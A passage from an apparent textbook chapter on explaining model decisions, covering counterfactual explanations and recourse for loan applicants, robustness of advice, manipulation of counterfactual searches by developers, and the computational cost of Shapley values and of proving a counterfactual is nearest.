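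Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict, since advice that does not work is of no use to the applicant. They also identify cases with no conflict, such as when the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. The direction to the nearest approved input is then both recourse sensitive and robust. A bank that approves everyone with a + b ≥ 0.9 meets this condition, and a refused applicant there should raise both features by the same amount. The bank that accepts either income or savings does not meet it, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are approved but (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them, is not.

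Many applicants can be close to a point where the scores jump, and each of them could find someone similar who received very different advice. This can happen even though, in a simple approve-or-refuse problem without constraints, the points with more than one nearest approved input have zero total area or volume. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting several directions, or all of them, instead of a single list of scores. Both applicants near (0.5, 0.5) would then learn that they could raise either their income or their savings, and could choose whichever is easier to change.

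## What is the smallest change that would alter the decision?

Attribution methods compare an input with a reference chosen beforehand. To find a nearest counterfactual, someone instead chooses a different decision, and a program searches for the closest input that would have received it. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who scores 0.5 or less, and the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 asks what would have led to refusal. The score min(a + b, 1) is 0.5 only when a + b is 0.5, so income and savings together would have to fall by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5.

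The search requires a target output, a measure of distance and a list of the features it may change, and each of these choices can alter the answer. It does not require a reference value.

### An explanation that keeps the model private

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed nearest counterfactuals shortly before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Lawyers disagreed about whether the regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, a part of the preamble with no binding legal force. Companies also had reasons to keep their models private, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing applicants from gaming the system.

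Wachter and colleagues argued that an explanation can be useful without revealing the model. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have led to approval can check whether the bank recorded their income correctly, challenge the decision if it did not, or plan a later application.

EU law has since moved closer to this proposal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated assessment of a person's creditworthiness, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, in a way the person can understand, which personal data it used and how. The court said that handing over the algorithm is not enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can therefore use counterfactuals to comply with the regulation, but is not required to.

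### How the search works

For an input x and a target output y′, Wachter and colleagues look for the counterfactual input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is the prediction loss, which is zero only when the model gives x′ the target output. The second is a penalty for the distance between x and x′. λ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to the distance penalty. In practice, the program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then repeats the search with larger values until the output is close enough to the target.

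In the loan example, let the target be 0.5 and the distance be the total absolute change in the two features. For inputs whose sum s = a + b is below 1, the program minimises λ(s − 0.5)² + (2 − s). The minimum is at s = 0.5 + 1/(2λ), which is 0.55 when λ = 10 and 0.505 when λ = 100. Because the distance penalty favours inputs closer to the applicant's, the output approaches the target as λ grows but never reaches it. Since the bank refuses only scores of 0.5 or less, the program should use a slightly lower target, such as 0.49.

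The search uses gradients, as training does, but it adjusts x′ instead of the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and found that any algorithm able to train the model seemed to work equally well.

Such a search can fail where the score is saturated. If it started from the applicant's own features, (1, 1), it would never move, because the score has a zero gradient there and the distance is already zero. Wachter and colleagues instead start each run from random values and keep the best result. The point (0.3, 0.4), for example, is below the ceiling, so the gradient can lead a run that starts there to a refusal. Several random starts make a good answer more likely but cannot prove that it is the nearest one. That proof requires the methods described in the next section, which need more computation.

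### Choosing a distance

The loan applicant has many equally near counterfactuals by one measure of distance and only one by another.

| Refused input (a, b) | Total absolute change | Euclidean (straight-line) distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.12 |

Every mixture of these three inputs also has a total change of 1.5. Euclidean distance selects (0.25, 0.25) because it squares each change, so two equal changes give a smaller distance than a large one and a small one with the same total. Depending on the distance measure, the applicant would hear either that both features had to fall by 0.75 or that one of many combinations would have been enough.

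Real features also come in different units, so Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. If five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 thousand dollars, the median is 40 and the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 50, so the MAD is 10. A rise of 5,000 dollars then counts as 0.5. The unusually high income of 90 has little effect on the MAD but would greatly increase the standard deviation. If more than half of the people share a value, the MAD is 0 and the feature needs a separate rule.

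Adding up absolute changes tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to explain. Suppose savings vary twice as much as income among past applicants, so that a one-unit change in income counts as 2 and a one-unit change in savings counts as 1. The search then reduces savings as far as possible before it changes income, and (0.5, 0) becomes the only nearest counterfactual.

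Wachter and colleagues showed the effect of the distance on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average (GPA) and entrance exam result. They asked what changes would have given each student an average predicted grade. The table shows the answers for two students.

| Distance | Student with GPA 3.7, exam 48.0 | Student with GPA 2.7, exam 18.3 |
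|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | GPA −1.6, exam 45.9 | GPA 8.4, exam 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 3.5, exam 33.1 | GPA 2.9, exam 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | GPA 3.7, exam 32.4 | GPA 2.7, exam 34.9 |

The unscaled distance counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change on the exam, although exam results vary far more, so it produces impossible GPAs. With the last distance, only the exam result changes.

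The data recorded race as 0 for white students and 1 for Black students, and the first searches returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. For both Black students in their examples, the nearest counterfactual changed the student's race to white and raised the exam result, so the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students, from the same network, left race unchanged. A counterfactual can therefore show that a decision depends on a feature, but the features it doesn't change may still affect the model's predictions.

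### Images and adversarial examples

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers had already been solving almost the same problem. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but the classifier labels it differently. Wachter and colleagues point out that one well-known attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so its result is a nearest counterfactual.

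Small changes to an image can have a large effect because an image contains many numbers. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608. Suppose each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the raw score for a class rises or falls at a rate of 0.01 as any one number increases. If every number moves by 0.004, about one step on a screen with 256 brightness levels, in the direction that helps change the label, the score changes by 196,608 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 7.9. This could easily change the label, but the image would look the same.

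An adversarial image shows which small change to the pixels alters the label, but not what about the photographed object mattered to the classifier. Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the set of realistic images, and conclude that a counterfactual should be possible as well as close to the original. Requiring as few changed pixels as possible would not fix the problem, because it would rule out simple changes to the whole image, such as brighter lighting.

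A generative model, which learns to produce new images like those it was trained on, can keep the search among plausible images. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use an encoder to turn an image into a short list of numbers z and a generator G to turn z back into an image. Instead of changing pixels, their method changes z in small steps,

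z ← z + η × ∇f(G(z)),

where η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to z. It stops when the score f(G(z)) reaches the target.

They tested it on handwritten digits, describing each with 64 numbers instead of 784 pixels. A classifier had mistaken one 6 for a 0, giving the correct label a probability of 0.15. The search gradually lengthened the stroke at the top left, and after 1,000 steps the probability was 0.70. However, encoding and regenerating the digit had already raised the probability to 0.27 before the search began, so part of the improvement came from the generator's imperfect copy, not from the longer stroke.

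The method has no distance penalty. Its search starts at the original image and stops when it reaches the target, so the result is usually close to the original but need not be the closest counterfactual. The generator may also limit what the search can reveal about the classifier. For example, if the classifier relies on a fine texture that the generator cannot produce, no counterfactual from this search will show it.

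### Staying near real cases

Searches on tables of personal data can also return off-distribution inputs. To discourage these, *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) penalises counterfactuals in sparsely populated regions. It uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a counterfactual with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much larger value marks an outlier. But *FCx* defines the factor over the generated counterfactuals, so a cluster of unrealistic ones could still score near 1.

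In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured distance to the decision boundary and support from real data separately. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings that large pretrained networks compute from images or text. They estimated the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two highest class scores by the length of that gap's gradient. For example, a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 4 put the boundary about 0.5 away. They measured support by the distance to the 20th-nearest real example of the new class.

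Both quantities helped predict whether a search with a fixed radius and number of steps would change the label. Accuracy was a much weaker predictor. On handwritten digits, the search's success rate differed by 65 percentage points between two models whose accuracy differed by 0.01. It differed by 19 points between two language models that classified film reviews with nearly the same accuracy. Some of these gaps could arise because the same radius covers more of one model's embedding space than another's. To control for this, Gemou and colleagues also kept the embeddings fixed and retrained only the final classifier from different random starting weights. The success rate still varied substantially while accuracy stayed nearly the same, so the position of the boundary alone can determine whether someone has a nearby counterfactual.

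### Many equally good answers

If (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) are equally close, it is misleading to present one of them as the reason for a decision. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, which their random starts often produce anyway. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) built this into the search with DiCE, introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. DiCE looks for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together by minimising

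(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The first two terms are the average prediction loss and the counterfactuals' average distance from the person's actual features. The third term rewards diversity through det(K), the determinant of a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)). The determinant grows as the counterfactuals move apart.

For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 when they are identical. If distance is the total absolute change, (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) are 0.5 apart and have a determinant of 0.56, while (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are 1 apart and have a determinant of 0.75. All three inputs are equally far from the applicant, so DiCE ranks the second pair higher. One counterfactual in that pair keeps as much income as possible, and the other keeps as much savings as possible.

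Offering a more diverse set of counterfactuals usually means recommending larger changes. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that produce up to five counterfactuals per person, using a neural network trained on German credit records. The counterfactuals from DiCE were on average 1.07 apart and 1.10 from the person's actual features. Those from Diverse Dist., which searches among existing cases, were 0.26 apart and 0.23 from the person's features. All the counterfactuals from both methods led to the better decision. People with few options may prefer the smaller changes, but anyone who cannot make the most obvious change may need the wider range.

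A list of counterfactuals is still specific to one person. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a program that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading but the mountains for one who likes skiing, so skiing is a valid counterfactual for the friend who likes reading. On a mild day, it chooses the cinema for skiers too, so liking skiing does not always rule out the cinema. Hot weather always rules it out, because the program then chooses the beach for everyone.

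Amgoud and Cooper set out nine desirable properties of counterfactual explanations and proved that seven combinations of them cannot be satisfied together. For instance, a method that always gives an explanation and includes only values that differ from the person's own cannot guarantee that those values lead to a different decision for everyone who has them. The properties also separate five types of counterfactual. Some identify the current values that would have to change, others identify new values that would be enough to change the decision, and each kind can describe either one case or the model as a whole. Nearly all existing methods, including every method that minimises a distance, belong to the least demanding type, in which the new values need only change the decision for the person who asked.

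A different type of explanation, called a necessary reason, would give the loan applicant a shorter answer. If each feature can only be 0 or 1, the pair "income 1 and savings 1" is a necessary reason for the approval, because changing both values leads to a refusal but changing only one does not. Amgoud and Cooper expect people to prefer necessary reasons because they are shorter, but not every decision has one.

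### Changes that a person can make

A counterfactual gives a person recourse only if they can make the change it describes. The search is therefore usually restricted so that it cannot change some features, such as race, and can change others, such as age, in only one direction. But these limits can hide facts about the model. If Wachter and colleagues had excluded race from their search, the law students would have received more practical advice, but the counterfactuals would not have shown that the predictions depended on race. An auditor looking for such dependence needs a search that lets these features change.

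Features can also change together. Someone who obtains a degree will be older by the time they finish, so a counterfactual that adds the degree but leaves age unchanged is impossible. FCx penalises such combinations. Experts can supply the rules about which features influence which, or an algorithm can infer them from the data by testing which features remain statistically related when others are held fixed. Inferred rules are less reliable, because it is often impossible to tell the direction of influence from records of different people.

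Causal links can also change which action is best. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) proposed searching for the real-world action that requires the least effort, instead of the smallest change to the model's input. Suppose the score is 2 × income + 3 × savings, as in the first section, and a person who saves 0.4 units of each extra unit of income is 6.4 points short of approval.

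| Action | Direct change | Resulting change in savings | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the savings entry | Savings +2.13 | +2.13 | 6.4 |
| Change only the income entry | Income +3.2 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Actually earn more | Income +2 | +0.8 | 6.4 |

If the search treats the features as independent and minimises the total absolute change, it recommends saving 2.13 units more. But earning 2 units more is enough, because 0.4 of each new unit of income becomes savings. The person has to make only this 2-unit change in income, although the resulting input is farther from the original, with a total change of 2.8 units. If 0.4 is an overestimate, the person could follow this advice and still not be approved.

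Wachter and colleagues left out causal models, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and explain, and that people can also use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. Treating the features as independent makes sense for that purpose, because a wrong entry for income does not alter the entry for savings. It makes much less sense when someone wants to know what to do next.

### Hidden assumptions

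Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such advice assumes that each recommended change corresponds to something a person can do, and that the training data show how hard one change is compared with another. If incomes vary widely between applicants, a rise of 5,000 dollars looks small under MAD scaling, but a particular applicant may have no way to earn it. The advice also ignores effects on the rest of the person's life. For example, a second job might pay for the loan but leave nobody to look after the children.

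Another assumption is that going further than recommended does no harm. Suppose the score were min(a + b, 3 − a − b), as in an example from the previous section, and a refused applicant had a + b = 0.4. Raising income by 0.2 would bring the score to 0.6 and gain approval. Raising it by 2.2 would bring the sum to 2.6 and the score back to 0.4, and the bank would refuse again.

Defenders can reply that many of these assumptions are adjustable. Wachter and colleagues describe their distance measure as a first choice, to be refined for each task, and a bank could ask applicants which changes are realistic for them. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, since the bank would have to learn more about people's lives to respect their choices. The bank also keeps the power to choose which of many counterfactuals to disclose. Disclosing more would limit that power but make it easier to work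 out the model, which the bank wants to keep private.

### How current methods compare

Ahmed and colleagues tested 27 recourse methods on four datasets and four kinds of model, with at most 50 people in each test, and found that none was best overall. The table shows results for a neural network that predicts credit default from 20 features. APAS and CEMSP treat the search as a constraint-satisfaction problem, CFVAE generates counterfactuals with an encoder and a generator, and ROAR is designed to give advice that still works after the model changes. The last column shows how far the counterfactuals are from the nearest training cases.

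| Method | Success rate | Features changed | Distance from the person | Distance from real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| APAS | 100% | 6.0 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| CEMSP | 100% | 2.2 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| ROAR | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 |

CFVAE's counterfactuals resemble real cases most closely, but they require the largest changes. ROAR alters all 20 features, which few people could do. Each average covers only the people for whom the method succeeded, so the short distance for Wachter and colleagues' method may partly reflect its failure on the other 30%.

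A method's success also depends on the model it explains. On records of criminal defendants, CFVAE succeeded for everyone when the model was linear but for only 38% when it was a neural network. The success rate of LARR, a newer method, fell from 100% to 0%. A method that works in a simple demonstration may therefore fail on the model a company uses.

### Advice that expires

A nearest counterfactual usually lies right next to the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can invalidate it. Suppose a refused applicant raises a + b to 0.51, just above the bank's cut-off of 0.5. If the bank then retrains its model and the cut-off rises to 0.55, it will refuse the applicant again. Advice to reach 0.6 would have worked under both models, but the applicant would have had to make a larger change.

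Robust methods look for advice with such a margin. ROAR, for example, searches for a change that would still alter the decision if the model's weights shifted by a limited amount in the worst possible direction. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven robust methods by finding counterfactuals for a neural network trained on the German Credit data. They then checked those counterfactuals on a network trained on South German Credit, a corrected release of the same records. The share that still worked ranged from 34% to 100%, depending on the method. Only 42% of APAS's counterfactuals still worked, although it did well in the table above. LARR reached 100%, although it had failed completely on the neural network for criminal defendants.

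Advice can fail even if the bank never retrains its model, because several equally accurate models may disagree about the same person. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, trained 24 linear models on German credit records and limited each person's total change to a distance of 2. Within this limit, each model had a successful change for 92.5% of people on average. All 24 models had one for 64.4% of people, if the change could differ from model to model. A single change worked for all 24 models for only 57.2% of people. Raising the limit to 5 increased this last share to 99.7%.

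Jabbari's method starts by giving every model equal weight and finds the change that works best across the weighted models. It then gives more weight to the models for which the change still works least well, and repeats the search many times. With 24 linear models and a limit of 2, it succeeded for 57.1% of people, almost the highest rate possible.

New models may still reject a change that many known models accept. In another test, Jabbari looked for the smallest change that 12 neural networks would all accept, then checked it on 50 others with the same design. On the German records, with a distance limit of 3, the smallest change satisfied all 12 networks for 94% of people, but it satisfied all 50 new networks for nobody. Jabbari's method, which uses the whole permitted distance to gain a margin, also satisfied the first 12 for 94% of people, and it satisfied all 50 new ones for 20%. Requiring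 all 50 to agree is a severe test, since a bank uses one model at a time. A bank could also solve the problem without a new algorithm by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

### Manipulating the search

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest developer can exploit the search for counterfactuals. They trained models on loan and violent crime data so that counterfactuals appeared to require changes of about the same size for a protected group and for everyone else. An auditor who compared the two groups would have found nothing wrong. But after a small, specific edit to a favoured person's record, the same search found a counterfactual that required up to 20 times less change. A developer could tell favoured applicants about this hidden shortcut and leave everyone else with advice to make larger changes.

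The trick depends on searches that can return a counterfactual that isn't the nearest one. Suppose a person's nearest counterfactual is 1 unit away. If their record changes by 0.1 units, the nearest counterfactual must still be at least 0.9 units away, because otherwise the two steps together would be a shorter route from the original record. So if a small change makes the reported distance fall twentyfold, the first search missed a much closer counterfactual. Auditors can make the trick harder to hide by starting the search from many random points and repeating it on slightly altered records. To rule it out, they need a method that proves no closer counterfactual exists.

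## How much computation do explanations by finite change need?

Proving that no closer counterfactual exists can take far more computation than finding a counterfactual. For both this proof and exact Shapley values, the number of inputs to consider can double with each extra feature. Counting model evaluations, meaning runs of the model on one input, helps compare methods.

With a fixed reference, occlusion requires one model evaluation for the actual input and one more for each of the d features. Exact Shapley values require 2^d evaluations, one for each set of features that could keep their actual values. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of features. Integrated Gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradients, depending on how the slope varies along the path.

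| Method | Cost | d = 10 | d = 30 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Tens or hundreds of gradients | 20–300 | 20–300 | 20–300 |
| Occlusion | d + 1 evaluations | 11 | 31 | 1,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d evaluations | 1,024 | About 1.07 billion | About 10³⁰¹ |

Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds per evaluation for a language model. At that speed, exact Shapley values would take 71 seconds for 10 features and more than two years for 30. Using more graphics cards would help with 30 features, but no computer could handle 1,000. Marginal replacement averages over many reference cases, which multiplies the number of evaluations. With 100 reference cases, even 10 features need 102,400 evaluations.

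The simplest way to save computation is to group features. With a 1,000-word document grouped into ten paragraphs, exact Shapley values need only 1,024 evaluations, but they no longer show which words mattered.

### Sampling instead of trying every set

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of switching the features, so permutation sampling estimates it from a random sample of orders. Every order starts at the reference and ends at the actual input, so the orders share those two evaluations and each needs only d − 1 more. For 30 features, 100 orders take 2 + 100 × 29 = 2,902 evaluations instead of about a billion. The estimates still satisfy completeness, because the credits in each order satisfy it.

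Sampling gives only an approximate value, and making it ten times more accurate takes a hundred times as many random orders. For the loan applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, income gets a credit of 1 in one order and 0 in the other. After m random orders, the typical error in its estimated value is 1/(2√m), which is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000.

Pairing each order with its reverse often reduces the error. In the loan example, a single pair gives income exactly 1/2. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in S have their actual values, and let S̄ be the set of all the other features. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part of v,

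v_odd(S) = ½ × [v(S) − v(S̄)],

and evaluating S together with S̄ gives this part directly. The rest of v, the even part, has no effect on the Shapley values, but without pairing it adds noise to the estimates.

The formula also explains why the scores min(a + b, 1), a × b and (a + b)/2 all gave income and savings 1/2 each. For all three, v_odd is 1/2 when both features are present, −1/2 when neither is, and 0 when only one is. The scores differ only in their even parts, which reflect whether one feature can replace the other.

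Kernel SHAP can fit its weighted sum to a random sample of sets instead of all of them, but two runs with different samples give somewhat different attributions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compared it with other sampling methods on models of 100 decision trees, whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, Kernel SHAP with paired sets approached the exact values fastest.

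On a dataset with 280 features, adaptive methods, which use more evaluations on the features whose effects vary most from set to set, were the fastest. This is probably because many of the features had almost no effect, so each of those needed only a few evaluations. To test this, the researchers added 100 useless features to the 10-feature dataset. All the methods became slower, but the adaptive ones slowed down least.

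A newer method, ShapleyOG, fits a statistical model to the outputs so far, then next evaluates the pair of sets expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 explanation tasks with 13 to 111 features, using up to 8,192 evaluations. On average it had the lowest error at every budget. It matched OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on the odd part of v, with as few as half the evaluations.

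ShapleyOG also takes time to choose the sets, about a quarter of an hour for 8,192 evaluations on the larger tasks. If each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, the evaluations themselves take only 82 seconds, and OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time when evaluations took 0.1 seconds or more each. It therefore suits large neural networks better than a bank's small scoring model.

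### Using the structure of a tree

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for decision trees without trying every set of features. Suppose a tree first checks a loan applicant's income and gives a score of 1 if it is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it checks savings and gives 1 if they are at least 0.5, and 0 if not. The applicant's income and savings are again both 1, and the reference values are both 0.

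An input that mixes actual and reference values reaches a particular leaf, or endpoint, of the tree only if r specific features have their actual values and l others have their reference values. The remaining features make no difference. In a random order of switching, the mixed input is at this leaf only after all r features have switched and before any of the l has. If the leaf's output is c, it therefore contributes

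c × (r − 1)! l! / (r + l)!

to the Shapley value of each of the r features, and

−c × r! (l − 1)! / (r + l)!

to that of each of the l features.

The tree's first leaf requires only the actual income, so it contributes 1 to income. The second requires the reference income and the actual savings, so it contributes 1/2 to savings and −1/2 to income. The third outputs 0, so it contributes nothing. Each feature's total is 1/2, as before.

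Because the Shapley value satisfies linearity, the method also works for models that add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. A model with 100 trees and 64 leaves per tree has 6,400 leaves to process for each reference case, whether the data have 30 features or 1,000. The results are exact for marginal replacement. A variant approximates conditional replacement using the share of training cases that went down each branch. It doesn't have to process the reference cases one by one, but its estimates are biased.

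TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models. For neural networks, DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over many references. DeepSHAP is fast, but its result is generally not the Shapley value, no matter how many references it uses.

### Learning to estimate Shapley values

FastSHAP trains a second neural network to produce all the Shapley values for an input in a single forward pass. Training adjusts this network to reduce the error in Kernel SHAP's weighted regression across many inputs. A perfectly trained network would return exact Shapley values.

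FastSHAP has to be trained before it can explain any predictions. If training took 10 million model evaluations and Kernel SHAP needed 2,000 for each explanation, FastSHAP would save evaluations only after 5,000 explanations. It could suit a bank that explains every decision, but not a researcher studying one surprising prediction.

FastSHAP doesn't guarantee accuracy for any particular input. Unlike sampling, it doesn't become more accurate when run for longer, and another training run can give different values. It also relies on a surrogate model trained to predict with some features missing, so its attributions follow conditional replacement, which tends to credit features that the original model doesn't use.

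The estimates may not add up to the right total either, so FastSHAP divides the shortfall equally among the features. If it estimated 0.6 for the loan applicant's income and 0.3 for savings, the total would be 0.1 too low, and the correction would raise the values to 0.65 and 0.35. Chen and colleagues note that this correction brings the values as a whole closer to the true ones. But it can make a single value less accurate, as it does here for income, whose true value is 0.5.

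### Long inputs to language models

Scoring each word separately can misrepresent a sentence even when the scores are exact. A model that classifies film reviews may correctly treat "Her acting never fails to impress" as praise. A method that gives each word its own score can then score "never" and "fails" as positive, as if each word were positive on its own. Finding their joint effect requires considering sets of words, and 100 words form about 79 million sets of five words or fewer.

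*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few of these sets matter, which avoids testing them one by one. It masks different combinations of words and writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set. Each term adds a fixed amount when an even number of words in its set are masked, and subtracts it when the number is odd.

SPEX divides the terms among 256 bins and designs the masks so that it can calculate each bin's total from the outputs. If few terms are large, many bins contain only one of them. To identify that term, SPEX reverses the masking of selected words throughout the batch, hiding those that were visible and showing those that were hidden. The bin's total changes sign if the large term's set contains an odd number of the selected words. SPEX identifies the set from a series of such tests, which it chooses with an error-correcting code so that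 it can still succeed if some results are wrong.

With the researchers' settings, the number of evaluations is about

3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂(n),

where n is the number of words or other parts. This comes to about 38,000 for 1,000 words, or 44 minutes at 0.069 seconds each. For long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. In one example with 128 sentences, the most important set of three contained exactly the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering the question.

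ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model evaluations as SPEX for the same faithfulness. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (*ProxySPEX*, 2025) noticed that when a set of words has a large joint effect, its smaller subsets usually do too. For the largest effects in two tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one member also had effects among the largest. Decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore fits trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, then extracts the important sets from the trees.

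Tests of ProxySPEX used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) evaluations, where n is the number of parts. That is about 1,300 to 5,300 evaluations for 100 parts and 9,200 to 36,900 for 512. ProxySPEX was 15–25% more faithful on average than a weighted sum of separate effects. Total time fell by a factor of about three for a small language model and about five for a model that matches images with captions, while the number of evaluations fell by more.

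Both studies measured faithfulness by how well an explanation predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs. Such masks hide about half the words, so the outputs may be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary text. The measure also suits some methods better than others. SHAP scored below zero, meaning that it predicted worse than the average output would. But SHAP's regression gives the most weight to inputs that keep almost all or almost none of their words, while the test inputs keep about half.

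SPEX assumes that few sets of words matter and can fail if many do. ProxySPEX also has trouble when a set of words has a joint effect but its smaller subsets have none, as when an output depends on whether exactly one of two words is present.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a method meant to correct the errors that come from replacing the model with trees. It calculates the joint effects in the trees exactly, then uses the same evaluations to estimate what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of Kernel SHAP to joint effects. Many of the tabular models were themselves made of trees, which could favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on other kinds of model.

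The correction can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of evaluations is much larger than n^(k−1) for joint effects of up to k features. With 1,000 features, the second condition requires far more than 1,000 evaluations for pairs and far more than a million for sets of three. Without the correction, ProxySHAP still works for more than 1,000 features, but some error may remain however many evaluations are used.

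### Proving that a counterfactual is the nearest

For a single decision tree, a program can find the nearest counterfactual by checking every leaf. Each leaf covers a range of values for each feature, so the closest point in it is easy to calculate. If the bank approves a score of 1 and refuses a score of 0, only one leaf of the loan tree above leads to refusal, the one where income and savings are both below 0.5. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant at (1, 1) therefore lowers both by slightly more than 0.5.

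Explanations are also easy to compute for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Suppose an applicant is 6 points short of approval and could change three yes-or-no answers, worth 4, 3 and 1 points. Changing the answers worth the most points first shows that two changes are enough, since together they add 7 points.

A ReLU network is built from units like max(0, ·), each of which is either on (above zero) or off. A program can find the nearest counterfactual by considering every combination of on and off units. Within each combination, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so the nearest counterfactual there is easy to find. The loan network has a single unit, h = max(0, 1 − a − b). When h is off, the score is 1 and there are no refusals. When h is on, the score is a + b, and the nearest refusal has a + b = 0.5. Checking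 both cases proves that the applicant's total change must be at least 1.5. But a network with 30 units can have about a billion combinations. A good program can rule out many of them early, though many may remain.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results on whether faster methods exist. A problem is polynomial if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. "Is there a counterfactual within distance k?" is in NP because anyone can run the model on a proposed counterfactual and measure the distance. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial algorithm for any of them could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial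 time. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult as these.

| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial |
| Perceptron | Polynomial |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Several perceptrons combined | NP-complete |
| Sum of decision trees | NP-hard |
| Perceptron, if a ReLU network judges which counterfactuals are plausible | NP-complete |

Finding the nearest counterfactual is hard when a model combines trees, because the nearest counterfactual for one tree may not change the decision of the whole model. Combining trees causes no difficulty for TreeSHAP, which can calculate Shapley values for each tree separately and add them up.

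### Why approximation is also hard

Even finding a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be close to the best can be hard. Artelt and colleagues studied this problem for the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which combines the error in the output with the distance from the original input. They proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value, such as 2¹⁰⁰ for a model of size 100. The result holds for binary features, and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees and models that average the nearest training cases.

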